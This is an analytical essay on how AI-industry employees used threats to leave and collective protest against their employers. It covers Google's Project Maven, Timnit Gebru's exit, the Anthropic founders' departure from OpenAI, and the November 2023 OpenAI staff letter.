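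In October Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract (*Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, The Spokesman-Review). It also complained that the Pentagon would choose only one supplier, and competitors feared that Amazon was favored to win. A company that is likely to lose a bid gives up little by withdrawing, so JEDI is weaker evidence of staff influence than Maven. But the engineers may have been partly responsible for the missing certifications, since Bloomberg had reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without measures such as the air gap.

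### Was the threat to leave credible and effective?

The letter contained no threat to leave, but many of its signatories could have left without much hardship. Tarnoff notes that Google's engineers were expensive to hire and train and could usually find another job. Managers had also faced such threats before. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance, several engineers threatened to resign over Google's alleged part in it, and Hölzle told them he supported them.

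Giving way cost Google little in the short run. The contract was trivial for a company whose parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $110 billion in 2017. Google kept the original $15 million because it let the contract run to its end. It gave up some goodwill at the Pentagon and the chance of $250 million a year.

Whether that concession was cheap depends heavily on the cost of losing an employee. Suppose that replacing an engineer costs $1.5 million, the invented figure from the earlier example, and that the whole $250 million would have been profit. Losing about 167 people, or 4% of those who signed, would then have cost as much as one year of the hoped-for work would have earned. But FStech's *Tech staff quit over fear of social consequences* estimates that losing a tech worker in Britain costs around £30,000, or roughly $40,000. At that price, Google could have replaced all 4,000 signatories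 for $160 million. The cost for Google's engineers was probably between the two figures, and the real profit would have been much less than $250 million, so the concession looks fairly cheap but not negligible.

One problem with this explanation is that by June, after Google had been refusing the employees' demand for months, only about a dozen people had left, or 0.3% of those who had signed. In the game described earlier, managers who see this should conclude that nearly everyone else is prepared to stay, and should keep the contract, but Google's managers gave in.

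Some employees may have been slow to leave because finding a new job takes time and shares vest on fixed dates. Managers could reasonably have feared more resignations as the renewal date approached. Tarnoff argues instead that employees could do damage without leaving or even stopping work. Managers at the big technology companies fear bad morale because unhappy engineers work less well and potential recruits hear about it. On this view, the dozen resignations mattered mainly because they showed how unhappy the other employees were.

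Tarnoff's explanation seems the more plausible of the two, but it requires a broader reading of the second condition, in which Google's losses from refusing the employees include lost effort and lost recruits as well as the cost of replacing people. Nobody outside Google can measure the first two.

### Press coverage and recruitment

Greene explained the decision by saying that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Li had predicted trouble with the press months before the letter. Bad publicity might therefore have ended the contract even if no employee had been willing to leave.

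But the employees were responsible for much of the publicity, which came from their letter, their resignations and leaked documents. In June Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would leak and start another round of press coverage. Publicity was one way the employees' voice worked, so it can't be treated as a completely separate cause.

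Google also had to think about future employees. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter against Maven, and universities train many of the people Google wants to hire. A contract can deter potential recruits without the company ever finding out.

Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, thought that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by a well-organised group that was outnumbered by the military veterans and their families at the company (Fortune, 2021). Brown did not admire the protest, but he agreed with the organisers that it had driven the decision. If the managers were as surprised as he believed, they may also have overestimated how many people would leave, which is how the weaker side can win in the game.

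### Maven without Google

Project Maven continued. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) adds that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which a different company maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020.

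Google had also been working on what Cukor hoped would become a kind of Google Earth for war. When Google left, he turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company he knew from Afghanistan. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which every American combatant command was using by 2026.

The employees may have slowed the programme. One member of the Maven team later claimed that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the technology. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some delay is plausible. The campaign succeeded for employees who wanted Google to stay out of the business of war, but mostly failed for those who wanted to keep AI out of drone warfare. The Pentagon could replace Google, just as an employer can replace a person who resigns.

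### Dragonfly and the walkout

Google's staff protested twice more that year. In August they learned from the press that the company was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees circulated another open letter, and two of them complained in an accompanying email that opposing one dubious project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Hundreds signed a public letter in November. Google abandoned Dragonfly, and one of its vice-presidents, Karan Bhatia, confirmed this to a Senate committee in July 2019. It is hard to know how much the staff's protests contributed, because American politicians, including Vice-President Mike Pence, had also attacked the project.

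On 1 November more than 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google's offices in fifty cities. A week earlier the *New York Times* had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after finding an allegation of sexual harassment against him credible. The protesters' main success was helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had made them take disputes with Google to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The organisers had also asked Google to include contractors in the change and to put an employee representative on its board, but it did neither.

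About five times as many people joined the walkout as signed the Maven letter, but the walkout arguably won less of what it asked for, so numbers alone evidently do not determine the result. Google agreed to end forced arbitration, which was a small concession, but did not grant staff a seat on the board, which would have given them a permanent say in its decisions.

In April 2019 Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who had helped lead the walkout, told colleagues that Google was retaliating against them. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would be demoted, and Whittaker said she would have to give up her outside work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating, and both had left by the end of July. In November Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests. Google said they had broken its data-security rules, while they said it was punishing them for organising.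 Organising a walkout is riskier than being one of 20,000 participants, because a company can identify the few organisers.

### Belfield's five factors

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made what was probably the first sustained attempt to apply Hirschman's ideas and the economics of bargaining to AI staff. The paper begins with advice from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that researchers who dislike what a company does should "vote with their feet". Belfield then assesses whether each of five factors from earlier research on unions' bargaining power favours AI staff.

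1. The company's product favours them. Online services need constant maintenance, so a company cannot build up stocks and wait for a dispute to end. Companies that sell to the public also have to worry about what the public thinks.
2. The structure of bargaining favours the employer. Few technology workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say in public, even after leaving.
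3. The way the company produces things favours the staff, because it depends on highly skilled people and cannot keep going with a skeleton crew.
4. Economic conditions favour them too, as long as the demand for AI specialists exceeds the supply.
5. So does their commitment to collective action, which Belfield thought fairly strong.

The evidence for the last two was thin. Estimates of the world's supply of AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so Belfield relied on high salaries as a sign of scarcity. On commitment, Belfield cited Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2019), a small survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those working in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all tech workers. The 16% comes from figures given by FStech: 59% of the AI workers had seen decisions they considered potentially harmful, and 27% of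 those had left as a result. This suggests that AI workers' threats to leave were unusually credible, but the survey did not establish whether any employer changed its mind.

The five factors explain Google's retreat better than they explain why other companies refused similar demands. In June 2018 Microsoft's employees asked it to end a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American deportation agency. The contract was about as large as Google's Maven contract and the engineers were just as employable, but Microsoft kept it. Microsoft sells more to businesses and governments than Google does, so it had less to fear from consumers and more government work to lose by setting a precedent. That fits Belfield's first factor and the idea of concession cost, but it also means employees' scarce skills were not enough to make a company concede.

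Belfield left open whether the supply of AI specialists would catch up with demand. Universities were training more of them, but a doctorate takes four to six years, and demand might grow just as fast. Belfield also left open whether the staff would remain cohesive. The early researchers had attended the same small conferences and shared many values. A much larger workforce might have less in common, although more of the newcomers would have taken ethics courses.

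Belfield also argued that companies' own mailing lists and chat rooms helped hold the staff together. Google's managers apparently agreed. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says that the company later shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organising there has become harder.

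## Two departures in 2020: Timnit Gebru at Google and the founders of Anthropic

In the last weeks of 2020, two senior AI researchers told their employers their conditions for staying. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team that studied the social effects of AI, wanted to know who had objected to one of her papers. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to report directly to the board. Neither got what they wanted. Gebru's employment at Google ended about a day later. Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and some of the group founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021.

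### A paper on large language models

Gebru had signed a letter against Project Maven while she was interviewing at Google. She took the job in September 2018 anyway, hoping that she and her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, could nudge the company from inside. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes some modest successes. Gmail's suggested replies tended to refer to an engineer as "he", and Google changed them after a team member spoke quietly to someone on the project. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers, although Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs much more widely.

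In the autumn of 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. These models learn to produce text from enormous quantities of existing writing. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, drew together earlier research, without new experiments, on the energy used to train such models and on the biases in collections of text too large for anyone to check.

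In November Megan Kacholia, an executive in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia had told Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to read aloud a document listing the objections but not to send it. Gebru replied with six pages of comments and questions, and Kacholia asked her again to confirm that she would comply.

On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, since nobody was accountable for acting on them, and to think about pressure from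 outside the company.

Kacholia replied the following evening that Google could not agree, and that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list were unacceptable from a Google manager. Jeff Dean, the head of research, told staff, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Platformer printed Dean's message and Gebru's email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru maintains that Google fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a post that appears in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. She had asked for conditions and expected to discuss them after her holiday.

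On either account, Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and it did. But she had expected to negotiate and then choose her own departure date. An employee who makes a conditional threat to leave in writing risks having her employer treat it as a resignation and decide when it takes effect.

### Why Google let her go

Gebru's threat to leave was probably credible. She was well known for a study showing that face-recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women far more often than white men, and she received job offers after leaving. The threat failed because Google was more willing to lose her than to grant what she asked for.

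She had already agreed to take her name off the paper, but granting her demand could have affected other papers too. If Google had named the reviewers, other researchers could have asked for the same, and managers would have found it harder to block a paper quietly. The subject was also commercially sensitive. According to Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, Google used such models in almost every English-language search. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as the work got closer to search and advertising.

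Dean said instead that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, not the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making the models more efficient. Many researchers found this unconvincing, because authors normally fix a missing citation by adding it. The conference accepted the paper, and it appeared in 2021 with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" listed among its authors, as Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* records.

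Some managers may have wanted Gebru to leave, in which case a threat to resign would have given her no leverage. She confronted colleagues over racism and sexism more openly than was usual at Google, and one researcher there called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Gebru blamed her departure on racism and sexism as well as censorship. If she was right, her managers may have valued keeping her less than her work justified.

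In 2019, a man whom Gebru and a colleague had reported for harassment accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own lawyers. By Gebru's account, Google backed off when those lawyers threatened to sue. A lawsuit would have embarrassed Google and cost it money even if the company placed little value on her work.

Gebru's skills did much more to protect her own prospects than to get Google to meet her demand. By June 2021 she had turned away from the technology industry and was raising money for an independent research institute. Most people in her field had worse alternatives, since jobs in AI ethics outside the big companies were scarce and paid much less, especially for those without a doctorate in computer science.

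### The protest and what Google changed

A public letter supporting Gebru gathered signatures from 2,695 Google employees, about two-thirds as many as had signed the Maven letter, and from 4,302 academics and others outside the company. Two weeks after her departure, her former team wrote to Sundar Pichai, asking Google to offer her a more senior position and Dean and Kacholia to apologise, according to Fortune (2020). Google did not reinstate her.

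The timing of the protest probably weakened it. When Kacholia turned down the deal, she faced a threat from one person, and the thousands of supporters came forward only afterwards. To satisfy them, Google would have had to reverse a decision it had already defended in public. By contrast, the Maven contract still had months to run when employees began to object, so Google could concede without reversing an earlier decision.

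Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January and dismissed her on 19 February 2021. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender. Mitchell belonged to the new Alphabet Workers Union, and VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell* notes that Gebru had recommended unions as a protection against retaliation.

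A few others left. David Baker, a director, resigned over the treatment of Gebru after 16 years at Google, and Bengio went to Apple after 14 years. An academic conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and one researcher turned down a $60,000 grant. Dean later admitted to a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Google's managers may well have underestimated the damage that losing Gebru would do. But very few of the employees who signed the letter resigned too.

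Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) lists several changes that Google announced on the day it dismissed Mitchell. Google would tie vice-presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, hire more staff to work on retention, and change how it handled sensitive departures. Dean apologised for how the company had treated the matter, but not for the decision itself. The change to executives' pay was fairly close to something Gebru had asked for in her email to the mailing list, where she complained that managers had no incentive to hire women. Her protest may therefore have had some effect after she left.

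Google moved in the other direction on the review of research, the subject of Gebru's threat. It promised a more streamlined process, but a source at the company told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who stayed, complained that company lawyers had toned down another paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology. This fits the idea of concession cost rather well, since Google was readier to adjust executives' bonuses than to let researchers criticise the technology behind its search engine.

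Some of the remaining staff took Gebru's advice about outside pressure. In March 2021 a group of them asked Congress to strengthen legal protection for whistleblowers, as VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers* reported. By then they had little reason to expect another internal letter to achieve more.

### The group that left OpenAI

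Amodei had much more success with threats of this kind before he left. A *Wall Street Journal* account carried by To Vima describes years of quarrels among OpenAI's leaders. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that the founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. Sam Altman, who was taking over the leadership, promised this, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Later Daniela Amodei, who co-led the work on language models, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

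The Amodeis therefore had leverage, at least over who worked on what, but Dario Amodei no longer believed what he was promised. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* assumes that a company that gives in does what the employee asked. An employee who expects the company to break its word gains less from a concession, and may prefer to leave even when management offers everything she wants.

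Towards the end of 2020 Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. To agree, Altman would have had to give up authority over his head of research and probably part with a co-founder. A group had already formed around Amodei to start a company, and Daniela Amodei was chosen to lead the negotiations over their exit. Dario Amodei may have preferred the new company to any terms Altman could realistically have offered.

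Reports of the group's size differ because some count the people who left OpenAI and others count Anthropic's founders. The *Journal* counted nearly a dozen people besides the two Amodeis, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes the founders as seven former OpenAI leaders.

By leaving together, the founders of Anthropic kept what they knew as a team. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes Daniela Amodei as saying in 2022 that they had wanted to bring the group together to make a focused research bet. It also links to the company's May 2021 announcement that it had raised $124 million. The subject of their work must have helped too, because investors would pay for people who could build large language models. Gebru's expertise was in the faults of those models, and she had to look for money in a field where donors and governments could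 not match what companies spent.

### Why they said they left

Explanations for the split have become more personal over time. An early press report, also quoted by Matuschak, attributed it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei described a group within OpenAI that shared strong convictions after making the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. By June 2026 he was saying that disagreements about safety were "not sufficient to leave" and that the real problem was dishonesty. In Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said he saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose aims he did not share.

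Hirschman gave trust little role in the choice between exit and voice, but Amodei's remark suggests that it matters a great deal, since complaining makes sense only if the listener might respond honestly.

Amodei now competes with Altman for customers and investors, so he has an interest in describing Altman as untrustworthy. The *Journal* also found less principled motives, including disputes over power and credit. For instance, Amodei was angry when Altman and Brockman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him.

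People who stayed at OpenAI made similar complaints under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Both have started their own AI companies, so they are not disinterested either. But Sutskever was one of the two men Amodei had wanted to keep out of power, so he seems an unlikely ally of Amodei's. The testimony makes the complaint about honesty more believable, but it does not establish how much that complaint mattered in 2020.

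### Did the departures silence those who stayed?

Hirschman expected the most concerned members to leave first, which would weaken the voice of those who remained. The first prediction fits OpenAI quite well. The people who left had been among those most worried about safety, and they included the head of research, who could argue with the chief executive in person.

The second half is more doubtful. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), describes how a wave of recruits worried about catastrophic risks "restocked" OpenAI's safety group and also joined Anthropic. Funding for this kind of research had risen above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double the earlier average. People on AI safety forums encouraged one another to work at the laboratories they thought most needed watching. OpenAI therefore gained new critics who took jobs there partly because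 they distrusted it, while Hirschman's railway had no such supply.

A new recruit presumably had less influence than a vice-president, so the number of concerned staff could recover without restoring their leverage. But some of those who stayed were also senior. One of them, Sutskever, wrote his memo three years after the split, and OpenAI's board then tried to remove Altman. That was a much stronger use of voice than anything Amodei's group is known to have attempted. The attempt failed, and nobody can say whether it would have succeeded if Amodei had still been there.

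The departures may even have encouraged opposition. Hao writes that after the split, a growing number of people who worried about AI came to see Altman in the worst light. Remaining staff can take a highly visible exit as a sign that something is wrong, much as East Germans did when others fled the country in 1989.

### A competitor as pressure on OpenAI

Before 2021, researchers who wanted to build advanced language models but disliked OpenAI's attitude to safety had few other places to work. Anthropic gave those still at OpenAI another possible employer, which needed their skills and claimed to share their concerns. This should have made their threats to leave more credible, but it also made it easier to leave without first pushing for change. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

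The departures harmed OpenAI well beyond the usual cost of replacing about a dozen people, because they led to a major competitor. By early 2026 investors valued Anthropic at more than $300 billion, and it was preparing to list its shares at about the same time as OpenAI. Altman could not have known this in 2020, but if he had, he might have considered Amodei's demand to report to the board reasonable.

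Amodei thinks competition can change other companies' conduct. In the Bloomberg interview he argued that if most of the industry does the right thing, the rest will have little choice but to follow. There is some support for this view. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win large business customers from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy linking its safety precautions to how capable its models became, and OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later. But the British government was asking all the leading companies for such policies at the time, so OpenAI might have written one anyway.

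Competition can also work the other way. A third strong laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry, as many people in AI safety had feared. Customers who dislike one company's rules can go to another. In early 2026, after the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon business in a dispute over the use of AI in war, Altman announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the Defense Department.

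Anthropic has had to compete on the same terms. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and suggested that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. It is unclear how to measure this at a company preparing for one of the largest share listings ever. Some of Anthropic's staff have since had doubts, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026.

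## OpenAI, November 2023: almost the whole staff threatens to leave

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the end of Monday 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and late on Tuesday the board agreed to take him back. Google's employees had needed about three months to win a smaller concession over Project Maven, but they were opposing their managers. OpenAI's staff had the support of most of their managers and the company's largest investor.

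OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and the staff used their leverage against directors whose duty was to put that mission ahead of profit.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever (also the chief scientist), Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever explained his role in an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The other three directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the technology chief. He did not expect the staff "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

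The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company. The remaining executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". That Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision to remove Altman, and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming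 company Twitch.

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had prepared for this. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told his lawyers on Saturday to draw up papers for a new company. At about 3 a.m. on Monday, New York time, he announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a research group at Microsoft (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). The employees' letter became public within hours.

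### The letter

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter in full. The signatories accused the directors of being incapable of overseeing OpenAI and quoted Toner's remark about the mission against them. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for everyone. They then said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Because the letter contained both a noncommittal statement and an ultimatum, people with quite different intentions could sign it.

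About 500 people signed the letter at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 out of 700, or 72%. The total passed 700 by Monday afternoon, when reporters put the headcount at about 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747, or 97%, by the end of the day. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he sat on the board whose resignation the letter demanded.

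On Monday night the other three directors were still refusing to reinstate Altman, but on Tuesday they agreed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for.

### Why leaving together cost so little

OpenAI's staff stood to lose more than the fifty researchers in the earlier example, who each had $200,000 in unvested shares at stake. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report that put the usual equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a salary of at least $300,000. An engineer who left alone would have forfeited any equity that had not yet vested.

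But if nearly everyone left, the shares would be worth very little even to those who stayed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* pointed out that each new signature lowered the expected value of the shares and so made signing more attractive. The amount a recent recruit would lose by leaving could fall from almost $2 million to almost nothing in a day, even if the contract stayed the same.

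Microsoft's offer removed most of the other risks. Nobody had to look for a job, and colleagues could expect to keep working together, so they would still be able to use knowledge that was useful only within their team. Among other offers, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and Fortune (2023) reports that he extended this to employees on American work visas.

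Some employees later said they had been bluffing. According to Sohail, one said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies. The promise of equal pay was only verbal, and another employee doubted that Microsoft would compensate them for their lost shares. If these employees were typical, the threat to join Microsoft was not credible in the strict sense, because those who made it would have preferred not to carry it out.

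But these employees spoke anonymously after they had won, when it was easy to say that they would never have gone. Employees who disliked Microsoft could also have left for another company. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because she feared losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. The directors had about a day to work out who was bluffing, and even a few hundred departures would have seriously harmed the company.

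Toner testified in Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave en masse (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). This is unusually direct evidence for the theory, since people who give in to a threat rarely explain under oath why they believed it.

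### Why the board gave way

At the invented price of $1.5 million each, replacing the 747 people who signed would have cost about $1.1 billion. The real cost would probably have been far higher. Investors were about to value OpenAI at $86 billion, or roughly $115 million per signatory. Some of that value lay in models and software that the staff could not take with them, but the 23 remaining employees would have struggled to do much with either.

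Money is still a poor explanation of what the directors did, because protecting the valuation was not their job. If Toner was prepared to see the company destroyed, no number of resignations would have made her give way. Murati evidently understood the board's position this way on Sunday night.

Microsoft's offer made that position much harder to defend. A mass resignation might otherwise have scattered the staff among several employers and slowed their work, but the offer meant that many of them could have carried on together under Altman at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors would have had no authority over them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about the best way to pursue the mission. It therefore seems to have made leaving easier for the staff and also given the directors a reason to fear departures that they might otherwise have accepted.

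Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. In Nash's formula, a merger would have improved what the board could get without its present staff. Sutskever said that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she has denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed that the other directors supported a merger. However, Lopatto (2026) reports her testimony that having Dario Amodei run OpenAI was "an option worth considering". It is hard to imagine the 747 people who wanted Altman back accepting a rival who had left his company.

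Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the crisis and that Nadella's job guarantee had forced the board to give in. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computers. The staff's threat was probably necessary, since Microsoft could not have absorbed a workforce that wanted to stay at OpenAI. It is much less clear whether the threat would have been enough without Microsoft.

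### Why people signed

The simplest explanation is money. A sale of employees' shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at an $86 billion valuation, was due to close in early December. Shontell judged on the Monday that the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was back on track as soon as he returned. One employee quoted by Sohail did not think Altman was the best chief executive, but said that millions of dollars were at stake.

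This suggests that the board might have met less resistance if it had waited a few weeks, until people had sold their shares. One participant in the forum discussion asked why it had not waited, and another replied that the board's majority was too fragile, though neither claimed inside knowledge. The reply fits Sutskever's account of waiting a year for the right moment.

Loyalty to Altman and to colleagues also mattered. Hundreds of employees posted hearts to support him, or posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) treats it as a sign of loyalty that some employees signed even though they could lose their visas if they had to quit. The risk was real but smaller than it looked, because other employers were competing to hire them.

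The staff also distrusted a decision that nobody had properly explained. In their letter, they complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations, according to PYMNTS. Toner confirmed at the trial that the directors had not heard Altman's side before dismissing him. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear". The secrecy may have made the dismissal possible, but it left the staff to judge the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

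Murati had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, and on Sunday night she told Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. She was then the first to sign a letter complaining that the directors had offered no evidence. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Toner thought that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told her colleagues what she knew, some of them might have hesitated to sign.

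Finally, some employees reported feeling pressure to sign. The campaign had powerful supporters from the beginning. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, and McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who held back risked being on a very short list of people who had not wanted Altman to return. By Monday afternoon, refusing to sign was more conspicuous than signing, which reversed the usual free-rider problem. Organisers of the Google walkout, by contrast, had put themselves in danger by taking part.

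The last couple of hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the first 500. It is impossible to tell how many people signed for each reason, because somebody who cared only about the share sale would have signed, and so would somebody who cared only about Altman, their team or fair treatment. A demand that serves people's principles, friendships and finances at once can attract nearly everyone. By contrast, about 5% of Google's staff signed the Maven letter, which appealed mainly to people with a moral objection to military work.

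### Loyalty to Altman, to OpenAI and to the mission

Hirschman expected loyalty to delay exit. In the condition for a credible threat, loyalty to the organisation is a reason to stay, as are the pay and shares an employee would lose. But Altman had already left for Microsoft, so for employees who wanted to keep working for him, loyalty to him was a reason to leave, and the stronger it was, the more credible their threat became.

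Loyalty to colleagues would normally keep an engineer at the company, but if her whole team was about to leave, it would encourage her to leave too. This helps explain how the threat could grow so quickly once people believed others would act on it.

OpenAI's mission did not make clear whether employees should sign. According to a report of her testimony carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She was therefore threatening to join Microsoft in order to stop people from joining it. She was unlikely to carry out the threat, but the board could not have known that from her signature.

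Signing the letter also did not show lasting attachment to Altman. A study that used signatures to measure loyalty would have placed Sutskever and Murati among the most loyal employees, but Sutskever left in May 2024, around the time that several safety researchers resigned, and Murati announced her departure that September, along with two senior researchers (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*).

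### Leverage against the board's mission

At OpenAI the staff had more leverage than at any of the companies discussed so far, and used it to overrule the directors responsible for the mission. This counts against a common assumption among people who hope that AI employees will make their companies more careful, which is that more leverage for staff would help. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board like OpenAI's may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The staff's victory made it harder for any later board to use that power, since everyone had seen that employees could overrule the directors.

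It also gave Microsoft a say in choosing the new directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their links to competitors. One was Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud during the Maven dispute. A candidate he suggested later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and others had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He also testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than their predecessors.

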